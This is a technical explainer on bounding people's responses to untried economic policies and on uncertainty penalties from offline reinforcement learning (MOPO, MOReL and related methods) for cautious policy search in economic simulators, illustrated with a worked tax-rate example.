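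Even the narrowest range includes revenue below the existing $7,652, so the analyst could not be sure that the reform would increase revenue. Manski then added the assumption that everyone in a wage group has the same elasticity of substitution between income and leisure. The data refuted this assumption, because no population of high earners satisfying it could have made the observed choices. Manski notes that empirical studies usually assume even more uniformity. He acknowledges that the experiment uses a very simple model of work, but richer models leave more possibilities open.

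### Responses that cancel out

Revealed preference is more informative when combined with a randomized experiment. In *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, Kline and Tartari (2016) studied Jobs First, a welfare programme that Connecticut tested against its old rules in the 1990s. Under the new rules, a woman kept her whole grant until her earnings reached the poverty line, and lost all of it if she earned a dollar more. In 1997, a mother of two could receive $543 a month while earning up to $1,111.

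The average effect on earnings was close to zero, which could mean that few women responded or that many responded in opposite directions. Kline and Tartari let preferences and job offers differ between women in any way. Their main rule was that if the reform did not make a woman's old choice worse, she would either keep it or switch to something the reform made better.

Suppose that 20% of women are off welfare and earn more than the poverty line under the old rules, and 16% are under the new rules. Then at least 4% of all women must have left this group, and more if others joined it. The reform did not make that choice worse, so the women who left must have switched to an option it improved, such as earning less and collecting the grant.

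Kline and Tartari found that at least 20% of the women who would have had relatively high earnings without welfare cut their earnings to qualify for it. At least 14% of the women who would not have worked took a job. A simulator calibrated only to the average effect might have agents who barely respond. A policy designer using it could propose a much larger grant with the same sudden cut-off and miss how many women would reduce their earnings.

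These bounds describe a policy that Connecticut tried. They can help an analyst calibrate a simulator's responses, but predicting the effect of a larger grant would take further assumptions.

### Can data set the maximum elasticity?

The tax example rules out large losses mainly by capping the elasticity at 1, so that cap needs justification. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, note that some early estimates were between one and three, but later studies mostly found values between zero and one. However, estimates based on small tax changes can be too low, as the Danish evidence suggested.

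Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, calculates how much this could matter. Suppose people tolerate an average loss of up to a fraction δ of their take-home pay before they adjust. If ε is the elasticity they would have without such frictions, the observed elasticity ε̂ satisfies

|ε̂ − ε| ≤ 2√(2εδ) / Δ

where Δ is the change in the logarithm of the share kept after tax. In the tax example, moving between a 20% and a 45% rate gives a Δ of 0.375. With an observed elasticity of 0.25 and a δ of 1%, the underlying elasticity could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.01. A maximum of 1 is therefore reasonable if frictions are the only problem.

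Small tax changes are much less informative. If the country's tax rate had only ever moved between 40% and 45%, the same observed elasticity would be consistent with an underlying elasticity anywhere from under 0.01 to about 11. Someone with an elasticity of 0.33 would lose only about 0.1% of take-home pay by ignoring that change, but more than a third of it by ignoring a rise from 40% to 80%.

Chetty applied the formula to fifteen estimates from earlier studies, which varied widely. With frictions of 1%, a single elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54 could explain all of them. Frictions of 0.5% were just enough to reconcile them, at an elasticity of 0.33. These results depend on the basic model being right apart from the frictions, so they do not cover a new response such as relabelling income.

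Economists also estimate the elasticity from bunching at kinks, which are incomes where the marginal tax rate jumps. Some people who would otherwise earn slightly more stop at the kink, forming a cluster. Blomquist and colleagues prove that the size of this cluster measures how strongly people respond only if the analyst also knows how many people would have had incomes in that range without the kink.

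For example, suppose the marginal rate rises from 0 to 16% at an income of $20,000, and 2% of taxpayers cluster there. With an elasticity of 0.2, the cluster consists of people who would have earned between $20,000 and $20,710 without the increase. With an elasticity of 0.8, that range extends to $22,990. The 2% could come from the narrow range, with many people per dollar of income, or from the wide range, with fewer. The two cases look the same in the data because all of these people are now at $20,000. A cluster shows that the elasticity is above zero, but any positive value can fit it.

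Existing methods assume a shape for the missing part of the income distribution. Blomquist and colleagues made a weaker assumption, that the density of preferences near the kink stays between its values on either side, and applied it to American tax returns from the 1960s. Because few people land exactly on a kink, the analyst must choose how wide a range of incomes around it to count as affected.

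| Incomes counted as affected | Usual estimate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Within $1,000 of the kink | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Within $2,000 | 0.16 | 0 to 0.39 |
| Within $3,000 | 0.34 | 0 to 0.91 |
| Within $4,000 | 0.39 | 0 to 1.52 |

Even the weaker assumption is hard to justify, as they acknowledge. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) instead limits how steeply the distribution of ability can rise or fall, but the data cannot determine that limit either. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) suggests adding new evidence by comparing incomes with those from a time or place without the kink. A simulator whose elasticity comes from a single kink should therefore be marked "partly assumed" in its audit, even at today's tax rates.

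### Bounds widen with distance

Some data contain enough price variation to show how the range of possible responses widens as a policy moves away from what people have faced. Suppose one group can buy health insurance for $50 a month and a similar group can buy it for $70, and 40% of the first group and 28% of the second do. At $60, between 28% and 40% would buy it. At $80, the share could be anything from 0% to 28%, and at $40, anything from 40% to 100%.

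Tebaldi, Torgovitsky and Yang (2023), in *Nonparametric Estimates of Demand in the California Health Insurance Exchange*, extended this reasoning to several types of plan at once. They used 2014 records for low-income adults, whose premiums varied with age and income. They grouped together the values a person could place on the plans that would lead to the same choices at every relevant price. They then used a solver to find the shares of people in these groups that fit the data and gave the largest or smallest change in coverage.

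About 28% of these adults bought insurance. Tebaldi and colleagues found that cutting subsidies by $10 a month would lower that share by 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Five standard models, which assume particular shapes for the distribution of preferences, gave estimates of 2.5 to 3.5 points. Much larger responses fit the data equally well, so the models' agreement is not strong evidence for their estimates.

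The range of possible responses was wider for larger changes in premiums, up to $20 a month in either direction. It was also wider for price cuts than for price rises, because the data contain less information about the 72% who had not bought insurance. The most flexible of the standard models gave a single prediction for each change, always near the end of the range where people respond least to price.

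They also tested the assumption that people of similar age and income value insurance similarly:

| Assumption | Fall in coverage, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same valuations within narrow age and income groups | 1.8 to 6.7 |
| Up to 20% difference between neighbouring ages and incomes | 2.2 to 10.2 |
| No restriction across ages | 1.6 to 8.7 |
| No restriction across incomes | 2.9 to 26.0 |
| No restriction across either | 0 to 28 |

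(The estimation method adjusts to the fit of each version, so the lower figure does not always fall when the assumption is weaker.)

Most of the precision comes from assuming that people with different incomes can be compared, so that is the assumption to check first. Removing a whole type of plan is a larger departure from the data than changing a price. The standard models estimated that removing the Silver plans would lose buyers $149 million to $292 million a year. The bounds put the loss at no less than $12 million a year, with no upper limit. All of these results hold insurers' decisions fixed, although insurers might well respond to such changes.

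The upper and lower bounds can be equal when a calculation needs no extrapolation. *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model* (2020), a study of school vouchers, found equal bounds for one measure because that measure depends only on demand at prices families had faced.

### Choosing a policy from a range

A government still has to pick one tax rate. Manski recommends first discarding any policy if another does at least as well under every possible response, then using a rule to choose among the rest. Suppose the options in the tax example are 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and the elasticity above 45% is constant and between 0 and 1. The table gives revenue compared with today's at elasticities of 0 and 1.

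| Tax rate | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +10% | +10% | 86 points |
| 50% | +22% | +11% | 73 points |
| 60% | +47% | +7% | 49 points |
| 70% | +71% | −7% | 24 points |
| 80% | +96% | −29% | 40 points |

A 50% tax beats a 45% tax in both columns and at every elasticity between them, so the government can discard 45%.

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the policy whose worst result is best. Here it chooses a 50% tax, which raises revenue by at least 11%. If the analyst assumes only that income does not rise with the rate, every tax above 45% could raise nothing, so the rule chooses 45%. An uncertainty penalty can be a milder form of this caution, depending on its strength.

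**Minimax regret** chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best option under the same response. If people do not respond at all, a 70% tax raises 24 points less than an 80% tax. If the elasticity is 1, it raises 18 points less than a 50% tax. Its maximum regret is therefore 24 points, the smallest in the table, so the rule chooses 70%. The rule counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss, which makes it much less cautious than the worst-case rule.

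Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. If the government added a 90% tax to the list, the rule would switch from 70% to 80%, even though nobody would choose 90%. For a policy designer that can set any rate, the upper limit on the search would therefore affect which rate the rule selects.

An analyst willing to assign probabilities to the elasticities can average the results instead. If elasticities of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best of the five rates is 80%. If 1 is twice as likely as 0, the best rate is 60%. Data from rates up to 45% cannot determine these probabilities.

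A government may care most about not doing worse than its current policy. With an elasticity of at most 1, every rate from just above 40% to about 66% raises more revenue than today's tax under every admissible response. A 65% tax raises at least 1% more, and in Simulator A it raises 42% more, which is most of the 52% gain projected for an 80% tax. A policy designer could apply this test by searching for each candidate's worst admissible response and rejecting any candidate that does worse than current policy under that response.

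*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) revises a risk-assessment tool for decisions about people awaiting trial, using the same standard that a new policy should not do worse than the existing one. Experiments in such settings may be impossible for ethical or practical reasons. The guarantee depends on the paper's assumptions, and other assumptions would lead to different extrapolations. For example, with a sharper version of one bound, the safe policy would never assign cash bail.

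### Are honest bounds too wide to use?

A range from a total loss of revenue to a 96% gain is no help to a finance minister, as critics often point out. But a single number would be more useful only if there were good reason to believe the extra assumptions behind it.

As with history matching, even a wide range can be enough to decide on a policy. Tebaldi and colleagues estimate that the $10 subsidy cut would save the government between $207 million and $602 million a year and cost buyers between $62 million and $74 million. The savings are uncertain by a factor of almost three, but even the lowest figure is well above the buyers' highest loss, so more precise estimates would not change which is larger. The comparison leaves out any harm to others from lower coverage.

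When the range is too wide to decide on a policy, new data can narrow it. Suppose the government tries a 50% tax and income is 0.841, as Simulator A predicts. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1 at tax rates above 50%, the range for the change in revenue under a 60% tax narrows from +7% to +47% before the trial, to +15% to +43% after it. The range for an 80% tax hardly changes, from −29% to +96% before the trial, to −24% to +91% after it. But the highest tax rate that is sure to raise more revenue than today's rises from 66% to 70%. A government could therefore raise the tax in steps and recalculate the bounds after each one, provided it waits long enough for people to respond.

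Manski suggests other sources of data, including randomized tax schedules, records of the same people under several tax rates, and surveys that ask what people would do. Surveys can cover rates no government has tried, but people may not predict their own behaviour well.

Bounds can also be too narrow. In the relabelling example where costs averaged 40,000, revenue fell 46% and the elasticity reached 4.8, so a maximum elasticity of 1 would rule that outcome out. The break-even checklist is a good test of such a limit, because it would show that many people gain by relabelling at rates well below 80%.

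## Penalizing uncertainty while searching for a policy

To make the search more cautious, the policy designer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each policy's simulated score, in proportion to how uncertain the prediction is. The method comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn from a fixed set of past records and cannot try anything new. A government with only its own tax history is in much the same position.

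Each record contains a state (such as the position of a robot's joints), an action, a reward and the state that followed. The program uses the records to learn a model of how actions change the state, and then searches the model for a good policy. To stop the search from exploiting the model's errors, it replaces the reward r with

r − λu

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the error counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, specifies that u should measure what the model does not know because data are limited, and leave out randomness that more data would not remove. Revenue from a sales tax may swing with the business cycle, for example, but if the tax has existed for decades, those swings are no reason to penalize it.

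### MOPO and its guarantee

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used this penalty to let a policy leave the data when the expected gain is worth the risk. Their guarantee rests on three steps:

1. A model misjudges a policy's total reward only because it predicts the wrong next states.
2. An error in predicting the next state changes the total reward by at most λ times the size of the error. Here λ is γc, where γ is the discount factor (the weight on the next period relative to this one) and c reflects how much future reward can depend on the next state.
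3. If u is at least as large as the error, subtracting λu removes at least as much reward as the model could have wrongly added.

The penalized score is then never higher than the true total reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for every alternative policy π,

true reward of the chosen policy ≥ true reward of π − 2λ × (total u under π)

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's performance by up to λu, and the penalty then subtracts another λu. If π is the policy that produced the data, u should be small, so the chosen policy should perform at least about as well as existing practice.

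The guarantee holds only if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, including where there are no data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version of u may not meet this condition. They train several neural networks on the same records. Each network predicts the next state with a standard deviation, and they use the largest standard deviation as u. This version of u mixes random noise with lack of knowledge.

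They also let the user choose λ. The theoretical value assumes that u is never smaller than the error, so they recommend a larger λ if u underestimates the error and a smaller one if u greatly overestimates it. The theoretical value can also be very large. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, c is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 would then carry a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels the largest possible reward.

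The most relevant experiments required the policy to go beyond the recorded data. In one, the records came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and Yu and colleagues then rewarded the cheetah for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, more than twice the score of the best attempt in the records. A similar method without the penalty averaged 2,971, with much more variation between runs. In another experiment, a simulated ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, and the unpenalized method scored 14.

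### Halting unfamiliar trajectories

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains several models and treats a state and action as unknown if any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. A simulated trajectory that reaches an unknown state and action moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. MOPO's penalty, by contrast, lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar conditions.

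Halting can be strict on a long-lasting tax. In an earlier example, a 45% tax on returns pushed wealth outside the range of the data in the ninth year. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the first eight years account for only a third of a permanent tax's discounted revenue. The designer would count only that third of the revenue, then subtract the penalty for halting.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends unfamiliar trajectories without the large negative reward. This would be risky if a simulator scored each year as a loss, such as deaths in an epidemic, because a policy that quickly reached unfamiliar conditions would end the simulation and avoid all later losses.

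Kidambi and colleagues prove that the sooner the best policy enters unknown territory, the further short of it MOReL may fall. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the same data can do much better. So if the best tax rate is 80% and the data stop at 45%, a better algorithm still isn't guaranteed to find that rate from those data alone.

MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 tests on simulated robots. A version without the uncertainty penalty often started well but got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the model. Data quality also mattered a great deal. On one robot, MOReL scored 6,028 with records from a partly trained policy and 2,698 with records from random actions.

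### Density, beliefs and medical treatment

Newer methods have overtaken these scores and changed how they measure u. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, base the penalty on density, which measures how common an action and the state that follows it are in the records. Their method, GORMPO, uses

u = tanh(max(τ − log density, 0))

where τ is a threshold. The penalty is zero when the log density is above τ. It is 0.46 when the log density is 0.5 below τ, 0.96 when it is 2 below, and almost exactly 1 when it is 10 below. The cap keeps training stable, but it means that going far outside the data costs little more than going moderately outside. A designer would still choose an extreme policy if the simulator promised enough extra reward.

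On one simulated robot, the density penalty raised the score of an unpenalized method from 64 to 90, where 100 is expert performance. When added to MOBILE, which already penalizes disagreement between models, it raised the score on another robot from 95 to 113. But with one of the five density estimators, MOBILE's score on a third robot fell from 116 to 49. Estimators that were better at recognizing unfamiliar data usually led to better policies, though on the second robot a poor estimator did as well as any other. Tumay and colleagues suggest that this estimator penalized almost everything and so kept the policy close to the data.

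They also applied GORMPO to records of patients with failing hearts, to learn when to reduce support from a mechanical pump. No method was best at all three goals of keeping patients stable, reducing support and avoiding frequent changes. The test patients were simulated, so the results do not show that the policy would be safe in a hospital.

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes uncertainty when searching for treatment rules that depend on a patient's whole history. Doctors never give some treatments to some patients, so the records cannot cover every combination. POLAR requires only that the records adequately cover the situations that the best rule would create. If the patient's next state is a linear function of known features, the gap in performance between the learned rule and the best rule shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients.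 POLAR outperformed existing methods on simulated data and on intensive-care records.

**Posterior beliefs.** *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) keeps the models that predict the lowest future reward and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/T), where q is the model's prediction and T controls how strongly the weights favour pessimistic models. Applying this once to the tax example, with T equal to 40% of today's revenue, gives Simulator B 55% of the weight at a 50% tax and 88% at an 80% tax. The method becomes more pessimistic as the simulators' predictions diverge. But its guarantee holds only if the true model is very likely to be among the candidates. Lin and colleagues consider this realistic when the data have good coverage, but the data do not cover an untried tax rate well.

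### What to penalize in an economy

In an economic simulator, the action is a setting of the policy levers and the state is the conditions agents face. An analyst can measure u at three levels.

A penalty on the policy levers might subtract 1% of revenue for each percentage point by which a tax rate exceeds 45%, the top of its calibrated range. Like any method that compares only levers, it misses cases where familiar settings lead the simulated economy into unfamiliar conditions. It also penalizes harmless new settings as heavily as dangerous ones.

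A penalty on **conditions** applies to each household whose wages, prices or wealth are rare in the data. Suppose a policy raises projected income by $500 per household and moves 20% of households into such conditions. If the penalty is $1,000 for each of those households, the score falls from $500 to $300 per household. This is the closest equivalent of GORMPO, though the simulator still generates the conditions.

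**Responses.** The analyst can run several simulators that fit the past and penalize a policy according to how much they disagree about how people would respond to it. This is usually the best of the three because it accounts for how much the policy's unfamiliarity matters. If the simulators agree that a new subsidy would barely affect anyone, the subsidy receives almost no penalty.

The disagreement needs to be in the same units as the score. If the goal is revenue, the analyst can calculate revenue in each simulator and use the spread as u. Examining people's simulated responses separately is still useful, because simulators can predict the same revenue for different reasons. People might work less in one simulator and relabel income in another, and a small change to the policy could then make the revenue predictions diverge.

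### The tax example

The score is the average of the revenues in Simulators A and B, and u is half the difference between them. Every amount in the table is a percentage of today's revenue.

| λ | Best tax rate | Average change in revenue | u | Change if A is right | Change if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | +22% | 19% | +41% | +2% |
| 0.5 | 56% | +20% | 10% | +30% | +10% |
| 1 | 50% | +15% | 4% | +19% | +11% |
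| 1.6 or more | 45% | +10% | 0% | +10% | +10% |

Without any penalty, averaging the two simulators lowers the best rate from Simulator A's 80% to 64%. At λ = 1, the average minus the penalty equals the lower prediction, so the designer maximizes revenue in Simulator B, as the worst-case rule would. Once λ reaches about 1.6, the penalty keeps the tax inside the calibrated range.

An 80% tax has an average gain of 12% and a u of 40%, so at λ = 0.5 its score is 8% below today's revenue. The designer would reject it even though one of the two simulators projects a gain of 52%.

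### When the simulators share a mistake

The penalty works here because Simulator B has a different response above 45%. An analyst is more likely to have several versions of Simulator A, all with a constant elasticity. Suppose the data put that elasticity between 0.24 and 0.26. At an 80% tax, versions with these two elasticities predict revenue gains of 54% and 50%, so u is only about 2% of today's revenue. If Simulator B is right, Simulator A's projection is too high by 81% of today's revenue, which is more than 30 times u.

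With λ = 1, the penalty would lower the best rate only from 80% to 79.4%. Lowering it to Simulator B's 50% would require a λ of about 49, and the models' disagreement gives no reason to choose such a large value.

More data make this worse. POLAR's formula for a linear model has the same property when the analyst uses it for a constant elasticity. Uncertainty about the logarithm of income is then proportional to the logarithm of the share kept after tax, so it is only 2.7 times as large at an 80% tax as at a 45% tax, however many tax returns the analyst has. Both uncertainties shrink towards zero as the data grow, even if people respond quite differently at 80%.

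Neural networks with the same architecture and training records can fail in the same way. Simulators whose agents all use the same language model may also agree because they share its mistakes. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, plan to train a language model to set policy in six macroeconomic simulators. They expect training on several simulators to make the model more robust in an unfamiliar one, but not to remove errors in the simulators' assumptions.

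The best remedy is to include simulators that differ in the responses they allow. For an 80% tax, one simulator might assume a constant elasticity, another might let people relabel income above a break-even rate, and a third might let them move abroad. A separate penalty on levers or conditions is a useful backup because it works even when the simulators agree.

### Choosing λ with held-out regimes

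Robotics researchers can tune λ by trying policies out. Tumay and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 100 runs in the simulated environment. A government can't try 100 tax systems, but it can compare u with actual errors on held-out regimes.

In the relabelling example, the analyst fits a constant elasticity to tax rates up to 30%. Suppose the analyst runs several versions of the simulator that make the same prediction at 30% but have different elasticities, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At each higher rate, u is the standard deviation of their predictions. The last column gives the λ at which the penalty would equal the error.

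| Held-out tax rate | Error in predicted income | u | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4 points | 0.07 points | 6 |
| 40% | 2.0 points | 0.15 points | 13 |
| 45% | 6.3 points | 0.24 points | 26 |

The last column doubles with each five points of tax, but it would be roughly constant if u measured the error well. The doubling is a sign that the simulators share a mistake. An analyst who chose λ = 26, based on the furthest regime, would subtract 33 points of income at an 80% tax, where the true error is 96 points.

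The analyst should therefore report the λ needed at each distance. If λ is stable across distances, the largest value is a reasonable choice, with some allowance for a policy further out than any held-out regime. If λ keeps rising with distance, adding a different kind of simulator and repeating the test is better than continuing to increase λ.

Another option is to choose the λ that would have led to the best policy in the held-out data. That test is uninformative in this example because a designer restricted to rates up to 45% picks 45% with or without the penalty, and of those rates, 45% does raise the most revenue. The harm occurs only at rates that no held-out regime covers.

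### Averages and worst cases

Uncertainty can also affect the choice of policy without an explicit penalty. In his 2018 work on optimal taxation, Maximilian Kasy models people's responses with a Gaussian process, the statistical tool that emulators use, and picks the policy with the highest expected welfare. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) also maximizes expected welfare, but with a different, very flexible prior.

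The choice then depends on the average, and the spread around it matters only through the measure of welfare. Suppose the goal is revenue and an analyst initially expects people to respond as in Simulator A. The data up to 45% match that prior, so the best estimate at 80% remains Simulator A's, and the method selects an 80% tax however wide the uncertainty is. If the analyst's prior were instead the average of A and B, the method would select 64%. Far from the data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the analyst should report results for several priors.

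*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to approximate how expected welfare in a simulator varies with the settings of a carbon tax, so that the search needs fewer simulation runs. Penalizing the uncertainty in that approximation would still not account for model discrepancy, the difference between the simulator and the real economy.

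Randomizing a simulator's parameters during training, which roboticists call domain randomization, also optimizes an average. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) points out that it does not protect against the worst case. Its value depends on what varies. Randomly switching between Simulators A and B gives a best rate of 64%, but if only the elasticity varies randomly, between 0.24 and 0.26, the best rate stays at 80%.

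In **robust control**, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics, a policymaker starts with one model, considers a set of alternatives close to it, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Suppose an analyst allows income to be up to 10% below Simulator A's prediction at every tax rate. The worst case is then 90% of Simulator A's revenue at every rate, and the best tax is still 80%. A uniform allowance of 53% would be enough to include Simulator B's income at an 80% tax, but it would not change the choice either. The allowance can change the choice only if it grows as the tax rate moves away from the data.

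Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, make the related criticism that fixed sets can miss people who change their behaviour in response to the policy. Their example is a self-driving car joining a busy lane, where other drivers may block an aggressive merge. Similarly, taxpayers may hire an adviser once the tax rate is high enough. Ganguly and colleagues model the other side as an opponent that chooses its actions to do the most damage, whereas real taxpayers try to keep their money.

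Worst-case planning can also exploit a model's errors. Herremans and colleagues had a simulated robot arm plan its movements against harmful disturbances. It did worse than the original controller until they limited unfamiliar predictions with MOReL's disagreement threshold, after which it did better. Allowing larger disturbances improved a hopping robot's performance up to a point, then reduced it.

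### Few economic applications

Economic policy designers rarely include a penalty for unfamiliarity. Zheng and colleagues reward the AI Economist's designer for increases in social welfare, with no term for uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers pessimism and the design of economic policy in separate chapters, and its simulation of offline learning concerns a firm setting prices.

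Dubey and colleagues subtract penalties from the reward. One is for invalid actions, including those outside set limits. Another grows with the square of the action's size, not with its distance from the calibration data. It therefore discourages large interventions, even of kinds that governments have used many times, and allows small ones that nobody has tried.

Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026), in *Neetyabhas*, design epidemic policy for a simulated community of 1,000 people, who decide whether to wear masks, get vaccinated and go shopping. The policy designer sets the dates of lockdowns and vaccination campaigns. The method deals with two kinds of uncertainty:

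- People may not follow the policy exactly, so during training an opponent alters part of each decision. If the designer starts a lockdown on day 20, the opponent prefers day 60 and the opponent has a 10% weight, the lockdown starts on day 24.
- Counts of infections and hospital patients may be wrong, so the network that evaluates decisions has random weights and averages over many draws of them.

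The version that handled both kinds of uncertainty did best on a measure that combined the severity of the epidemic with how much results varied. Standard methods did about as well when there was little noise. This is good evidence that training with noise helps when noise is the problem. But the simulator assumes that about 10% of people violate a lockdown. If that share rose to 40% in a long lockdown, the method would not account for it, because neither kind of uncertainty covers how people's behaviour changes under an unfamiliar policy.

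*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) may be closer to what tax policy needs. It treats the choice of policy as a statistical decision based on possibly noisy estimates of policy effects, and applies this to monetary policy. When there are estimates for only a few kinds of policy shock, it searches only the policies that combinations of those shocks can produce. This strictly limits extrapolation to new kinds of policy, though a combination can still be much larger than any past shock.

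### The cost of caution

A penalty can rule out a good reform only because it is new. In the tax example, a government that uses λ = 1 chooses a 50% tax and, if Simulator A is right, gives up additional revenue worth 33% of today's total. With no penalty, it would choose 64% and, if Simulator B is right, lose 9% compared with the 50% tax. Too much caution can therefore lose more revenue than too little, which is also why minimax regret gave a higher rate than the worst-case rule.

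One of Yu and colleagues' datasets included many records from an expert policy for a hopping robot. Imitating the records scored 112, the model-based method without a penalty scored 56, and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) similarly observes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include it. Accurate uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen λ should in principle prevent this, but both are hard to obtain.

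How much the penalty restricts the choice of policy also depends on what a country has already tried. If one country has tried tax rates from 20% to 45% and another has always charged 40%, the same penalty leaves the second country much less room to change its rate. Its current rate then looks safest mainly because it has never tried another.

Keeping the current policy can be risky too. As a population ages, an unchanged pension system may face a ratio of workers to pensioners that is absent from the calibration data. The analyst should calculate u for the current policy under future conditions and subtract the same penalty from its score, because otherwise the comparison favours keeping the current policy.

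Dubey and colleagues describe another way a penalty can favour inaction. If the penalty applies immediately but the benefits of intervening take several quarters to appear, a learning algorithm may settle on doing very little before it finds a useful intervention. An analyst can check for this by starting the search from several active policies as well as from the current one.

It also helps to run the search at several values of λ and list the policies that lose only because of the penalty. A large u is a reason to avoid a policy that would be hard to reverse, but it can be a reason to test one that a government could try in a single region and then withdraw. Reinforcement learning programs often favor uncertain actions when experimenting is safe, because those actions provide the most information.
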